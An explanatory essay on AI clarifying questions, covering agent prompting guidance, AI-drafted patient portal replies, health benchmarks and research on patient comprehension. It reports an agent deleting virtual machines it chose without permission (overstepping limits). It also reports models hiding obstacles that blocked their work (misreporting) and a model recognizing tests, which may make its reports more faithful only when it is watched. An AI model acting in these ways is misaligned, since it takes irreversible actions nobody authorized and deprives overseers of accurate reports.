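All three conditions often hold for a programmer using an editor like Cursor. The programmer sees each edit as a proposed change, usually knows the project well enough to judge it, and can run the code to see what it does. Rejecting a wrong edit restores the old version. OpenAI's prompts for GPT-6.2 encourage agents to keep this possible, for example by working in a separate copy of the project or in a draft that someone must approve before it takes effect.

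These conditions don't always hold. A programmer who gets changes to forty files at the end of the day may accept them all after reading only the summary. The shop owner from the earlier example, who doesn't program, could judge an assumption about currency but not one about how the page handles two sales recorded at the same time. Some actions on a computer also can't be undone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and the tests run on it, includes an example of an agent proceeding without asking. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal use, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work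 on one of them might be gone. The user could tell from that explanation that Sol's assumption was wrong, but too late to prevent the deletions. Under the prompt OpenAI now recommends for GPT-6.2, an agent in this situation should stop before deleting anything.

### Medication advice

Suppose the clinic's assistant follows the same practice with the dizzy patient from the first section, who didn't name the new pill. It might make a plausible guess and state it openly, writing, "I'm assuming this is an ordinary blood pressure tablet and not a beta blocker. You can skip tonight's dose and call us in the morning."

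The patient may not read that first sentence closely, since they want to know whether to take the pill tonight. Even if they read it closely, they may not be able to judge it, because they may not know their pill is a beta blocker. By the next morning they have missed a dose, and if stopping suddenly has caused chest pain, correcting the assumption won't undo that.

The patient also has no equivalent of Cursor's review step, which lets a programmer look at a change before it takes effect. The patient acts on the advice at home, where neither the assistant nor the clinic can see what happens.

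OpenAI's four reasons to stop may not cover this case, depending on how the model interprets them. The assistant only sends a message, and the patient is the one who skips the dose, so a model that applied the rule about irreversible actions only to its own actions would continue. A more careful reading would make it stop, because it is arguably blocked without the name of the drug. A clinic could remove the doubt by adding a rule that the assistant must ask whenever the answer depends on which drug the patient takes. Singh and Okcular's proposed check for safety-sensitive answers would help the assistant notice an unstated assumption, but here the assumption was already stated.

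Wording can make an instruction more likely to work. The message could read, "Look at the name on the box. If it ends in 'lol', don't skip any doses before speaking to us." The names of most beta blockers end that way, so the patient can check the box, which would work better than asking them to confirm a drug class they have never heard of. The clinic could also borrow the idea behind the GPT-6.2 question tool and have the assistant ask for the drug's name and, in the same message, send any advice that doesn't depend on it.

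An assistant sometimes asks a question to get permission, and a good guess can't replace the answer. The GPT-5 guide contains a deliberately flawed prompt for an assistant that schedules medical appointments. One line forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, while another tells the assistant to assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. OpenAI uses the example to show that contradictory instructions impair GPT-5's reasoning. A patient booked this way hasn't consented, even if the assistant picks a time the patient would have chosen and the patient can cancel it.

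### Final answers for people who did not follow the work

A user can judge an assumption only if they understand the sentence that states it. OpenAI warns developers that after long tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra's final answer can contain shorthand from its own reasoning or from other agents. OpenAI's sample prompt tells the model to treat the final answer as the user's first look at the work and to write it from scratch for the intended reader. The user should never need the earlier progress updates, which the interface collapses once the final answer appears.

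An agent's report can be hard to understand when the reader lacks the agent's context. After two hours on the sales page, an agent might report, "Kept option B for the mixed rows and patched the fallback." The agent compared options A and B an hour earlier, but the owner never saw that comparison, and may know every word in the sentence without knowing what the agent did. The agent could instead write, "Some sales were in dollars. I converted them to euros at the exchange rate on the day of each sale. If the bank was closed that day, I used the previous day's rate." The owner could then object to the choice of rate.

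In conversation, the owner could have cleared this up by asking "option B?" An agent working alone overnight doesn't get that question, so it has to anticipate what the reader doesn't know. The instruction should help with missing context, but it can't supply missing expertise, such as knowing which pills are beta blockers. OpenAI has a separate prompt for messages to outside readers, in which it instructs the model to consider who will read the text and include the background they need. The guide gives no figures on how much either prompt improves understanding.

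### Obstacles that models leave out

If the agent doesn't state its assumption, the user has nothing to judge or correct. Suppose the shop owner asks for a price list updated from a supplier's new file. The agent can't find the file, uses last year's prices and reports that the list is ready. The list looks complete, so the owner has no reason to ask about it.

OpenAI found a related problem in its newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex,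 its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions.

The comparison was between models, so it doesn't show that instructions to keep going cause omissions, though they could plausibly contribute. One of the GPT-6.2 sample prompts includes an instruction not to give a partial answer unless the model has no way to proceed, and a model that has learned to avoid partial answers might present an incomplete job as finished. But the same guidance includes instructions to flag assumptions and to stop when something concrete blocks the work, which should reduce omissions if the model follows them. Training that rewards answers for looking finished, described in the previous section, could produce the same behaviour without such a prompt.

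The success of the Codex instructions suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to. It is less certain how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, expects alignment tests to become more misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing that it was being tested, and a model might report obstacles more faithfully when a task looks like a test.

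Developers can also make omissions easier to spot by specifying the report's format in advance. For extracting facts from documents, Singh and Okcular tell the model to fill in a set list of fields and to enter "null", meaning no value, when the document lacks one. For complex tasks, they suggest a short report with a heading for open questions. On a price list made this way, the prices from the missing file would be blank, and the owner could see the gap without knowing that the file was missing. This works only if the model leaves the field empty instead of filling in last year's price.

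## Questions missing from AI replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients write to their care team through a patient portal, a secure website or app connected to the medical record. Replying takes clinicians a lot of time, so some hospitals now use a language model to draft replies for clinicians to check, edit and send. Epic, which sells medical record software, includes such a tool. Clinicians have often answered the same messages themselves, so researchers can compare the model's replies with theirs.

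Without special instructions or training, the models in these comparisons rarely ask patients questions and usually explain the problem or propose a treatment instead. But clinicians who are short of time seldom ask questions in their written replies either, so the gap between models and clinicians is smaller than it appears from the main figures.

### What clinicians and models write

The most detailed comparison comes from Dartmouth. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, started with 610,000 portal messages from primary care at one hospital system. They kept 146,000 conversations in which a patient wrote first and a clinician wrote back. They used 144,000 of these for training and drew on the other 2,000 for three test sets:

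- 300 real messages, with the replies that 196 clinicians had sent through the portal at the time.
- 300 other real messages, with new replies from four paid primary care nurses.
- 100 partly synthetic messages that the researchers could publish, with replies from paid clinicians.

Each message came with a summary of the patient's chart, including current medications, so nobody needed to ask for facts already on file. With help from clinicians, the researchers sorted the contents of replies into eight themes. For example, "Has your pain only been in your lower back?" is a symptom question, and "Your iron levels look normal" is a medical assessment. A program then labelled every sentence in the replies and drafts.

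They tested three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers (Llama 3, a medical version of it called Aloe, and Qwen3) and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS). To protect patients' privacy, the larger models were given only the synthetic messages. The table gives the share of replies with each kind of content. The small models wrote their drafts in the last row with only an instruction to respond as the patient's doctor.

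| Who wrote the reply | Symptom questions | Medication questions | Medical assessment | Treatment plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, average of the three sets | 36% | 30% | 34% | 19% |
| Clinicians, replies sent at the time | 5% | 2% | 38% | 27% |
| Paid nurses, real messages | 23% | 9% | 31% | 24% |
| Paid clinicians, synthetic messages | 79% | 79% | 33% | 5% |
| Small models without adaptation | 2% | 5% | 89% | 82% |

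On average, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and the models in 2%. Clinicians asked about medications in 30% of replies and the models in 5%. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies.

The clinicians' averages probably overstate how often they ask in ordinary practice. The paid clinicians used a form to write what they would include if they had unlimited time. It had a separate box for each theme, and a box for symptom questions is a strong hint to ask one. Some of the synthetic messages were also very vague, such as one from a patient who felt weak and wondered why. The averages count all three sets equally, although the synthetic set has a third as many messages as each of the others. Weighting by number of messages would lower the clinicians' rates to about 23% for symptoms and 16% for medications.

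In the replies they sent, clinicians asked about symptoms 5% of the time and about medications 2%. The models' rates are about as low, but they are averages over all three sets, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

The difference in assessments and treatment plans is more robust, since it appears in every set. Clinicians whose written replies ask no questions often don't answer the medical question either. More than half of the replies they sent coordinated care, for instance by saying when the clinic would be in touch. A doctor who writes "Please come in on Thursday" can still ask questions at the appointment. An AI draft that explains the likely cause and suggests a treatment may remove that opportunity. When three clinicians each answered the same 40 synthetic messages, all three asked about symptoms in 53% of cases, and in 93% of cases none of them offered a treatment plan.

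### Getting drafts to ask

Seegmiller and colleagues tried four ways of bringing the small models closer to clinicians. Only two of them led to many more questions:

| Method | Symptom questions | Medication questions | Medical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show five similar past exchanges | 1% | 5% | 79% |
| Fine-tune on 144,000 past replies | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| List the themes in the prompt | 26% | 13% | 94% |
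| Preference training on the themes | 29% | 20% | 28% |

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples, in this case replies that clinicians had sent to earlier patients. If those replies resembled the ones in the first test set, only about one in twenty asked about symptoms, so a model that copied them well would hardly ever ask. The same training cut medical assessments from 89% of drafts to 23%, which suggests that the models learned their clinicians' habits. The training data left out the clinicians' phone calls and appointments, so a model could learn not to ask questions in a reply without learning that clinicians asked them in those conversations instead.

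The themed prompt listed eight kinds of content that a good reply might contain, including both kinds of question. With this prompt, the models' replies included many of the missing questions but kept almost all of the assessments, so a single reply often contained both.

Preference training started with the fine-tuned models. A larger model made two versions of their drafts, one with content on a theme added and the other with it removed. Training then favoured the version with the added content. That version often contained more questions, and the models learned to ask them while keeping most of the restraint they had learned from fine-tuning. Raters, by contrast, may prefer a finished answer over a question.

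### Counting a clinician's edits

The Dartmouth researchers mainly wanted to estimate how much editing a draft would save. Their measure, edit-F1, treats the clinician's reply as the target. A judging model checks whether each sentence of that reply has matching content in the draft. A sentence with a match saves work, while one without a match counts as an addition the clinician would have to make. Draft content that matches nothing in the reply counts as a deletion.

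Suppose a clinician answers the dizzy patient from the first section in four sentences. The first is sympathetic, two ask about fainting and how long the dizziness lasts, and the fourth tells the patient to keep taking the pill for now. The model's draft has eight sentences. It is sympathetic and tells the patient to keep taking the pill, then spends six sentences on possible causes. That makes two matches, two additions and six deletions:

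- Precision, the share of the draft worth keeping, is 2/8 = 0.25.
- Recall, the share of the clinician's reply already in the draft, is 2/4 = 0.50.
- Edit-F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 0.50 / (0.25 + 0.50) = 0.33.

The measure gives every sentence the same weight, so leaving out the question about fainting lowers the score no more than leaving out the sympathy. A draft can also score higher without including any questions. If the model deleted three of the sentences about causes, precision would rise to 0.40 and edit-F1 to 0.44.

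On the two sets with paid clinicians, the unadapted small models averaged 0.10 and 0.16. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the themed prompt had the best result on the synthetic set, 0.26. When one clinician's reply was used as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24, which means much of the editing comes from differences between clinicians rather than from bad drafts.

A second version of the measure checks only whether the draft and the reply contain the same themes. With the bare instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.49 for symptom questions on the synthetic messages, GPT-OSS 0.42 and Gemini 0.16. With the themed prompt, they scored 0.87, 0.80 and 0.71. The models were clearly able to ask about symptoms, but these scores don't show that they asked at the right times. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 79% of their replies to those messages, so a model that asked every time would score 0.88. The nurses'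 set is a better test because the nurses asked only 23% of the time, so asking every time would score just 0.37. The small models reached 0.45 on it with either the themed prompt or preference training, which is only slightly better than asking every time.

### What raters reward

In an early comparison, *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (2024), Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues asked 16 physicians to rate replies without telling them whether staff at NYU Langone Health or GPT-4 had written them. The AI drafts scored higher than the human replies for communication (3.70 against 3.38 out of 5) and about the same for information. Of the replies they scored low for information, physicians called 62% of the human replies incomplete, compared with 33% of the AI drafts. They more often criticized the AI drafts as irrelevant or too long.

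Physicians barely agreed about any of this. The researchers had also removed about a third of the patient messages they reviewed, because raters couldn't judge replies to them without outside facts such as a medication name. Clarifying questions may have been most useful in replies to those messages.

The AI drafts also scored at a higher reading level, grade 8.1 on a standard readability formula compared with 6.5 for the staff's replies. Small and colleagues warned that this could cause problems for patients with low health literacy, but they did not study patients.

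A later comparison used newer systems and harder messages. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages from patients of a Mayo Clinic cancer radiation department. Epic's built-in drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality. Two systems run by the hospital, which searched the patient's records before writing, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. Their advantage was largest in completeness and empathy, and smaller in correctness.

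When the answer is in the patient's records, searching them is a good alternative to asking. A system that could read the dizzy patient's chart would probably find the name of the new pill, but not whether the patient fainted this morning. Using records can also make a wrong answer look tailored to the patient. In one prostate cancer case, all three systems recommended a blood test every six months, which was wrong for that patient. Another draft mentioned a medication that wasn't in the patient's chart.

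Cao and colleagues included only exchanges with one patient message and one reply. This made the comparison manageable but excluded conversations in which a clinician asked a question and gave advice after the patient answered. Reviewers also complained that Epic's drafts discussed uncertain questions without answering them. The researchers acknowledge that some of this caution may have been appropriate, but a vague reply is less useful than a specific question.

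*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of error that drafts contain. The Stanford team developed the list using a sample of 1,000 from 246,588 message threads, with a language model proposing additions and a physician reviewing them. The final list has 59 kinds of error, covering clinical reasoning, communication, privacy, bias and accessibility.

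Several of these errors are omissions, such as an incomplete answer to the patient's query, missing instructions about what to do if things get worse, or a message that is too short. Counting omissions as errors is reasonable when a reply should settle the matter. But a checker could also penalize a draft that asked one good question and saved its advice for the next message.

The Stanford work also suggests which errors get past clinicians. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they didn't. Clinicians seemed to reject drafts with obvious faults, such as another patient's data. Errors like failing to direct a patient to more urgent care were slightly more common in the drafts they used. That difference could easily be chance, since the checker found only 36 errors in those drafts. It is plausible, though, because clinicians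 have to think of what a fluent reply lacks, which is harder than spotting a wrong name.

All three teams gave credit for completeness in some form, but neither they nor Seegmiller and colleagues tested whether patients understood the replies.

### How HealthBench scores a question

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, does give models credit for asking. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model must answer. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Physicians write a list of criteria for each conversation, worth between −10 and +10 points. One of the seven themes is context-seeking, which covers whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them. The score for a reply is:

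score = points from all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Scores below 0 count as 0. Suppose the criteria for the dizzy patient's message gave 8 points for asking which pill it is, 7 for warning against stopping suddenly and 5 for listing the emergency signs, and subtracted 9 for advising the patient to skip a dose without knowing the drug. The long reply from the first section, which gives the warning and the signs, would score 12/20, or 0.60. The short one, which only asks questions, would score 8/20, or 0.40. A reply that did all three would get full marks. If the physicians gave the question more points, the short reply could score higher than the long one. As in most preference training, a reply gets no credit for the better advice that its question might lead to.

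HealthBench can also reward models for not asking questions. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician writes that a tuberculosis patient's oxygen is falling fast, and the model gets 5 points if it doesn't ask for unnecessary context.

Models' overall scores on the benchmark have improved. According to *Medmarks* (2026), its 1,000 hardest conversations were chosen from those on which leading models scored below 32%. On that set, Ravichandran and colleagues report 46% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-5.1 and 42% for GPT-5.2. Their company's medical assistant scored 68% overall and 62% for context-seeking. The GPT-5 models' scores cover accuracy, completeness and other criteria as well as asking questions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model asks more.

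OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access wrote replies to sample conversations, and a second group of physicians compared these with replies from several models. The second group found that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, failed to seek needed context less often than older models or the physicians who wrote replies. OpenAI doesn't give the rates, but the result fits the Dartmouth finding that clinicians often don't ask questions in writing, and it suggests that newer models may be getting better at this than clinicians.

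Other tests treat a question as one of several acceptable responses. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removes the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A model passes if it asks about the missing information, acknowledges that it is missing, or expresses suitable uncertainty, so it could do well without ever asking a question.

AI judges and clinicians can also disagree about what makes an answer incomplete. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared their assessments of the same medical answers. When both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. When only the AI judges called an answer incomplete, they had usually flagged something inessential. Training a model to satisfy such judges could produce longer answers that still lack what a clinician would want.

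### What patients leave out

If a model doesn't ask questions, its answer depends on what the patient thinks to mention. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that users may leave out important context without realizing it, which can lead to misleading answers.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes controlled research in which models identified conditions accurately when given written medical scenarios directly. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the same models, accuracy fell by more than half, to the level of people without a model. Sayres and colleagues attribute the gap to people's difficulty in providing the necessary details. A model that scores well on complete descriptions can therefore be much less useful to someone who doesn't know which details are important.

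Sayres and colleagues, who work at Google, then tested whether asking questions helps. They adapted Gemini 2.5 Flash to seek context and had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both this version and the original. The original's first replies contained no questions 90% of the time, while the adapted version's contained at least one clarifying question 88% of the time. People found the adapted version more helpful and more relevant to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use next time.

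Conversations about symptoms were longer with the adapted version (5.0 turns) than with the original (3.3). People spent more of their messages answering the adapted version's questions, whereas with the original they more often asked it to expand on something it had said. The adapted version also showed its answers in a separate column, so the layout may explain part of the difference. The researchers measured what people thought of the conversations, but did not test what they had understood or whether the advice was right.

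An earlier round of the Google research showed that a model's questions can go unanswered when they are buried in long replies. The questions came at varying places, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. In another round, a model asked questions for at least four turns before giving any answer, and all ten participants replied to them. Eight of the ten preferred it to a version that answered immediately.

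Sayres and colleagues also cite work in which models performed worse when told to ask clarifying questions, so the questions have to be good.

### Asking before the message is sent

In *Using large language model to guide patients*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2024) at Vanderbilt propose an AI that reads a patient's draft message and suggests questions to answer before sending it. They wanted to reduce the back-and-forth that follows an incomplete message, and they cite a review of 5 million messages in which about 30% of threads had three or more messages. Each round can add days, and some patients never answer the clinic's question.

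An undated Vanderbilt Health article on the project gives the example of a patient who thinks they have another urinary infection and asks whether they need antibiotics. The clinic would normally write back to ask about fever, back pain and blood in the urine, which could mean the patient needs an examination. If the AI asks first, the clinician gets the answers along with the request.

Liu and colleagues tested the questions on seven real messages. Five physicians rated three sets of AI questions and the questions that the care team had actually asked, without knowing which were which. One set came from CLAIR, a model that the researchers had trained on Vanderbilt's own messages, and the others came from GPT-4 with a simple and a more complex prompt. The scores are out of 5:

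| Source of questions | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care team | 1.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| CLAIR | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4, complex prompt | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The differences in usefulness were small enough to be due to chance. The other differences show a trade-off, because the most complete questions were also the hardest to understand and answer. For a patient with a dull pain under the ribs, the care team asked about other symptoms and how long the pain had lasted. GPT-4 with the complex prompt made eight requests, including one that listed nine possible symptoms. A clinician might want all of that information, but a patient in pain might give up before sending the message. Liu and colleagues didn't ask patients to answer any of the questions, and they note that longer messages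 could add to clinicians' work.

If it works, the Vanderbilt design would shorten conversations without losing information. A typical exchange has four messages: the patient's request, the clinic's question, the patient's answer and the clinic's advice. Asking the question earlier reduces this to two, because the patient's request then includes the answer. An AI draft that skips the question also reduces it to two, but the clinic never gets the answer. A hospital that counted only portal messages would record the same reduction in both cases.

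## What a patient's lack of questions shows

Many patients leave an emergency department with a wrong or incomplete idea of what to do next. Most of them don't realize it, so they don't ask questions. Others know they are confused but keep quiet. Hospitals are a good place to study this because researchers can compare what patients say they understood with what they can explain. The results support premise 2 of the argument in the first section, that a lack of questions is weak evidence of comprehension, though the main figures probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is.

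### Patients who think they understood

In *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions*, Engel, Heisler and colleagues (2009) interviewed 140 adults, either emergency patients or their main caregivers, after discharge. Each person rated how well they understood the diagnosis and its cause, the care received, the care needed afterwards, and the reasons to come back. The researchers then compared what people recalled about each topic with the medical record.

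In 78% of cases, the person's understanding was deficient on at least one topic, and in 51% it was deficient on two or more. People reported difficulty only 20% of the time when their understanding was deficient. Of the deficits, 34% concerned care after leaving the hospital, which patients have to manage on their own, and 15% concerned the diagnosis.

These figures come from a strict test that counted anything short of complete agreement with the record as deficient. A patient who forgot one minor detail could fail and still have good reason to report no difficulty. The record may also have contained things that nobody told the patient. Because the interviews took place after discharge, they missed any gap that a patient had already noticed and cleared up by asking. The 20% therefore describes only the gaps that remained after the visit. It doesn't reliably show how often patients notice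 confusion during a conversation, but it is a good guide to what a clinic can expect to hear about after patients go home.

*Patient understanding of discharge instructions in the emergency department* (Sheikh, Brezar and colleagues, 2018) avoided two of these problems. Medical students noted what doctors at The Ottawa Hospital said while discharging 100 patients, and questioned each patient as soon as the doctor had left the room. Two physicians then graded the answers, separating harmless gaps from serious ones, in which the patient's account was unrelated to what the doctor had said or contained a mistake that could lead to harm.

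| Topic | Any gap | Serious gap |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 47% | 29% |
| Treatment | 70% | 33% |
| Follow-up | 55% | 24% |
| When to come back | 91% | 64% |

Serious gaps were much less common than gaps of any kind, but nearly two thirds of patients still had a serious gap about when to come back. These percentages exclude patients whose doctor never mentioned the topic. Doctors skipped at least one of the four topics with 42% of patients. A patient who was never told when to come back has no confusing instruction to ask about, so the conversation can seem complete.

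Sheikh and colleagues found that serious gaps in understanding are common, but they did not ask patients to rate their own understanding, so their results don't show whether patients overlook those gaps. In *Examining patient comprehension of emergency department discharge instructions* (2015), researchers asked 75 patients how well they understood their instructions, then questioned them on the details. The correlation between patients' ratings and their measured understanding was 0.22, too weak to rule out chance in such a small group. It is close to the average of about 0.25 to 0.27 from the reading research in the first section. The correlation was higher among women (0.33) and people with less than four years of college (0.34), and about zero among men and the most educated patients, but with so few people in each group, those differences could also be chance.

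*Impaired comprehension of diagnostic procedures and medication instructions* (Hvidt, Madsen and colleagues, 2013) describes a questionnaire given to 102 patients leaving a short-stay hospital unit in Denmark. Depending on the topic, 88% to 100% said they had understood, and older and younger patients were equally confident. But only 54% of those aged 65 or over could correctly recall their medication instructions, compared with 78% of younger patients.

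A doctor interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* described how such a gap can last for months. The doctor told a patient with diabetes, who was taking glipizide, to add a second drug, metformin. Three months later, his blood sugar was still high. When the doctor asked if he was having any problems with the metformin, he said it was fine. The doctor then learned that he had stopped taking the glipizide because he thought the new drug replaced it. He had no reason to call the clinic during those three months, since he thought he was following the plan.

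Some patients who say they understood may know that they didn't. *We ask, "Does that make sense?" and patients say, "Yes"* (Coleman, 2026), a lecture by a professor of family medicine, raises this possibility about research in which patients overestimate their understanding. A patient who hides confusion from a doctor may also hide it from a researcher, so the patients in Engel and colleagues' work may have noticed more than 20% of their gaps. A warmer invitation to ask questions could help someone who is hiding confusion, but it wouldn't help the man with diabetes.

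### Patients who know they are confused

*Reasons for inpatients not to seek clarity* (Mabuza, Omole and colleagues, 2014) reports on a 2010 survey of 264 inpatients at a large hospital near Pretoria, South Africa. Of these, 152 said there was something they hadn't understood and hadn't asked about. All 152 had also said that patients have a responsibility to ask.

Many patients thought the doctors and nurses were too busy, and some said that staff had told them not to ask questions. Some worried that they would look stupid. Others had no one to translate from English, were afraid of bad news, or had given up after different doctors gave them conflicting explanations. One man had been too weak to talk. One woman said it had never occurred to her to ask about her medicine. The total of 152 probably overstates the number of confused patients a little, because a few explained that they already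 knew about their condition.

Some patients didn't ask because they trusted the staff. One man said he sometimes didn't think he needed to understand, because the doctors knew what they were doing. That can be reasonable on a ward, where a nurse brings each pill at the right time. It is riskier after discharge, when he has to know which pills to take and which symptoms mean he should come back.

Shame about reading keeps other patients quiet. Okuhara and colleagues describe an early survey in which nearly 40% of the patients who acknowledged reading difficulties felt ashamed of them. *How the stigma of low literacy can impair patient-professional spoken interactions* (Easton, Entwistle and Williams, 2013) reports that 67% of the 58 patients with low literacy in that survey had not told their spouse, and 19% had told nobody. Okuhara and colleagues also cite a later survey in which 47.8% of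 patients at the lowest reading level reported shame, compared with 6.5% at higher levels. Someone who has hidden a reading problem from their spouse is unlikely to phone a clinic and ask what a word in a letter means.

Easton and colleagues also spoke to 29 adults in Dundee, Scotland, who were getting help with reading, writing or numbers. Several described pretending to understand a doctor. One teenager said she would answer "Yeah, okay" to the doctor's long words, then go home without knowing what they meant. Others claimed to have forgotten their glasses, promised to read something later or made an excuse to leave. None could remember staff treating them badly after learning about their difficulties, but most had made sure that staff never found out. These people had sought help, so patients who never have may hide their difficulties even more carefully.

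This kind of silence can affect consent to treatment. Before an operation, a doctor explains the risks and alternatives so that the patient can make an informed choice. In *Shame, health literacy and consent* (2023), Lyons and Dolezal argue that a patient who is too ashamed to admit confusion loses much of this protection. The patient may agree to something they would have refused if they had understood it, though Lyons and Dolezal don't think shame makes anyone incapable of deciding. The signed form doesn't show whether the patient understood.

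The patients most likely to misunderstand may also be among the least likely to ask questions. *Patients With Limited Health Literacy Ask Fewer Questions During Office Visits* (Menendez, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2017) reports this pattern among patients seeing hand surgeons. In *Assessing Health Literacy Among Hospitalized Patients*, Jaroń, Grajek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 203 patients at a Polish rehabilitation clinic about their time in hospital. Among those with higher health literacy, 95% said they'd had the opportunity to ask the doctor about what they were told, compared with 81% of the others. The survey doesn't show whether doctors gave the second group fewer chances to ask or those patients didn't recognize or take the chances they had.

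*Equity in Choosing Wisely and beyond* (Muscat, Cvejic and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison, an online experiment with 1,439 Australian adults. Participants imagined seeing a doctor about low back pain and being offered care of little value, then wrote down five questions they would ask. The researchers counted how many matched a recommended list, which covers whether the treatment is necessary, its risks, its costs, simpler options and what happens if the patient does nothing.

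| Measure | Limited health literacy | Adequate health literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions matching the list | 0.74 | 1.29 |
| Willingness to follow the plan without asking more (out of 10) | 7.46 | 6.94 |
| Confidence in asking questions and taking part in decisions (out of 100) | 84.9 | 84.6 |

People with limited health literacy thought of just over half as many of the recommended questions as other participants, but they were equally confident about asking. So a clinic can't find the patients who need help by asking whether they feel able to ask questions. The scenario was imaginary, though, and people with limited health literacy were more likely to have had back pain (42% against 30%), which may have affected what they wanted to know.

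Patients may find it easier to type an embarrassing question to a chatbot than to ask a busy doctor. If so, they could ask chatbots more of the questions they now keep to themselves. They still wouldn't ask about gaps in their understanding that they haven't noticed.

### Fewer calls after a rewrite

Clearer instructions can improve comprehension. Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic (2024) tested this in *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. At a US veterans' hospital, they wrote standard instructions for 12 common diagnoses, with subheadings and bullet points. The instructions covered the diagnosis, new medicines, care at home, how long the illness should last, reasons to return, and follow-up. The researchers asked 25 patients about these topics before the change and 20 patients after it, and compared their answers with the clinician's. Patients could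 look at their papers while answering.

The group given the rewritten instructions scored significantly higher overall, most clearly on how long the illness should last and when to return. But the two groups had different diagnoses, and only clinicians who volunteered used the new instructions, so the rewrite may not explain the whole difference.

Russell and colleagues also cite a hospital that simplified its discharge information for injured patients. Afterwards, both phone calls from patients and readmissions fell. The rival hypothesis from the first section, that questions fall because people understand more, is plausible here. The drop in readmissions makes it more convincing, since calls could have fallen without any gain in understanding.

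Suppose a clinic's discharge letter leaves patients with 100 gaps in understanding. They notice 20% of them, the rate Engel and colleagues found, and phone the clinic about 10. The clinic considers two rewrites, which its staff or an AI model could produce.

Rewrite B sounds more reassuring. It replaces the original's "seek review if symptoms persist" with "your symptoms should settle as you recover". Some readers had wondered how long "persist" meant. They no longer wonder, but they still don't know when to call. Across the whole letter, rewrite B makes half of the gaps readers had noticed feel clear, without filling any of them.

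Rewrite C includes the line "call us if you still have pain on Friday". It fills half of the gaps, including half of those patients had noticed.

The number of calls is a product:

calls = gaps × share that patients notice × share of noticed gaps that they phone about

| Letter | Gaps | Share noticed | Share phoned about | Calls | Gaps left if every call repairs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 | 90 |
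| Rewrite B | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 95 |
| Rewrite C | 50 | 20% | 50% | 5 | 45 |

Both rewrites halve the number of calls, so the number of calls doesn't distinguish them. But rewrite C leaves 45 gaps, while rewrite B leaves 95, more than the original letter, because fewer patients phone and get an answer. The clinic could also halve its calls without changing the letter. If a longer wait on the phone line meant patients called about only a quarter of the gaps they noticed, the original letter would also lead to 5 calls.

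### Asking patients to explain it back

Coleman argues that most of the ways clinicians habitually check a patient's understanding are misleading. Patients nod and say "mm-hmm" while they are lost. "Do you have any questions?" can make their minds go blank, and "Does that make sense?" encourages them to say yes. Patient surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. In the American surveys Coleman cites, more than nine in ten patients said their clinicians always or usually explained things clearly.

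Teach-back replaces these questions with a short demonstration. *Teach-back*, a systematic review from 2020, defines it as a loop:

1. The clinician explains something to the patient.
2. The patient explains it back in their own words, or shows how they would do it, for instance with an inhaler.
3. The clinician corrects any misunderstanding.
4. The patient explains it again, so that the clinician can check whether the correction worked.

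Suppose a nurse sees the dizzy patient from the first section and finds that the new pill is a beta blocker. She tells the patient to keep taking it, to stand up slowly, and to call an ambulance for fainting or any chest pain. Then she says, "I want to be sure I explained that clearly. What will you do tonight?" The patient answers, "Take the pill, unless I'm dizzy." The patient thinks this is the plan and would have had no questions about it. The nurse explains that the patient should take the pill even when dizzy, then asks again.

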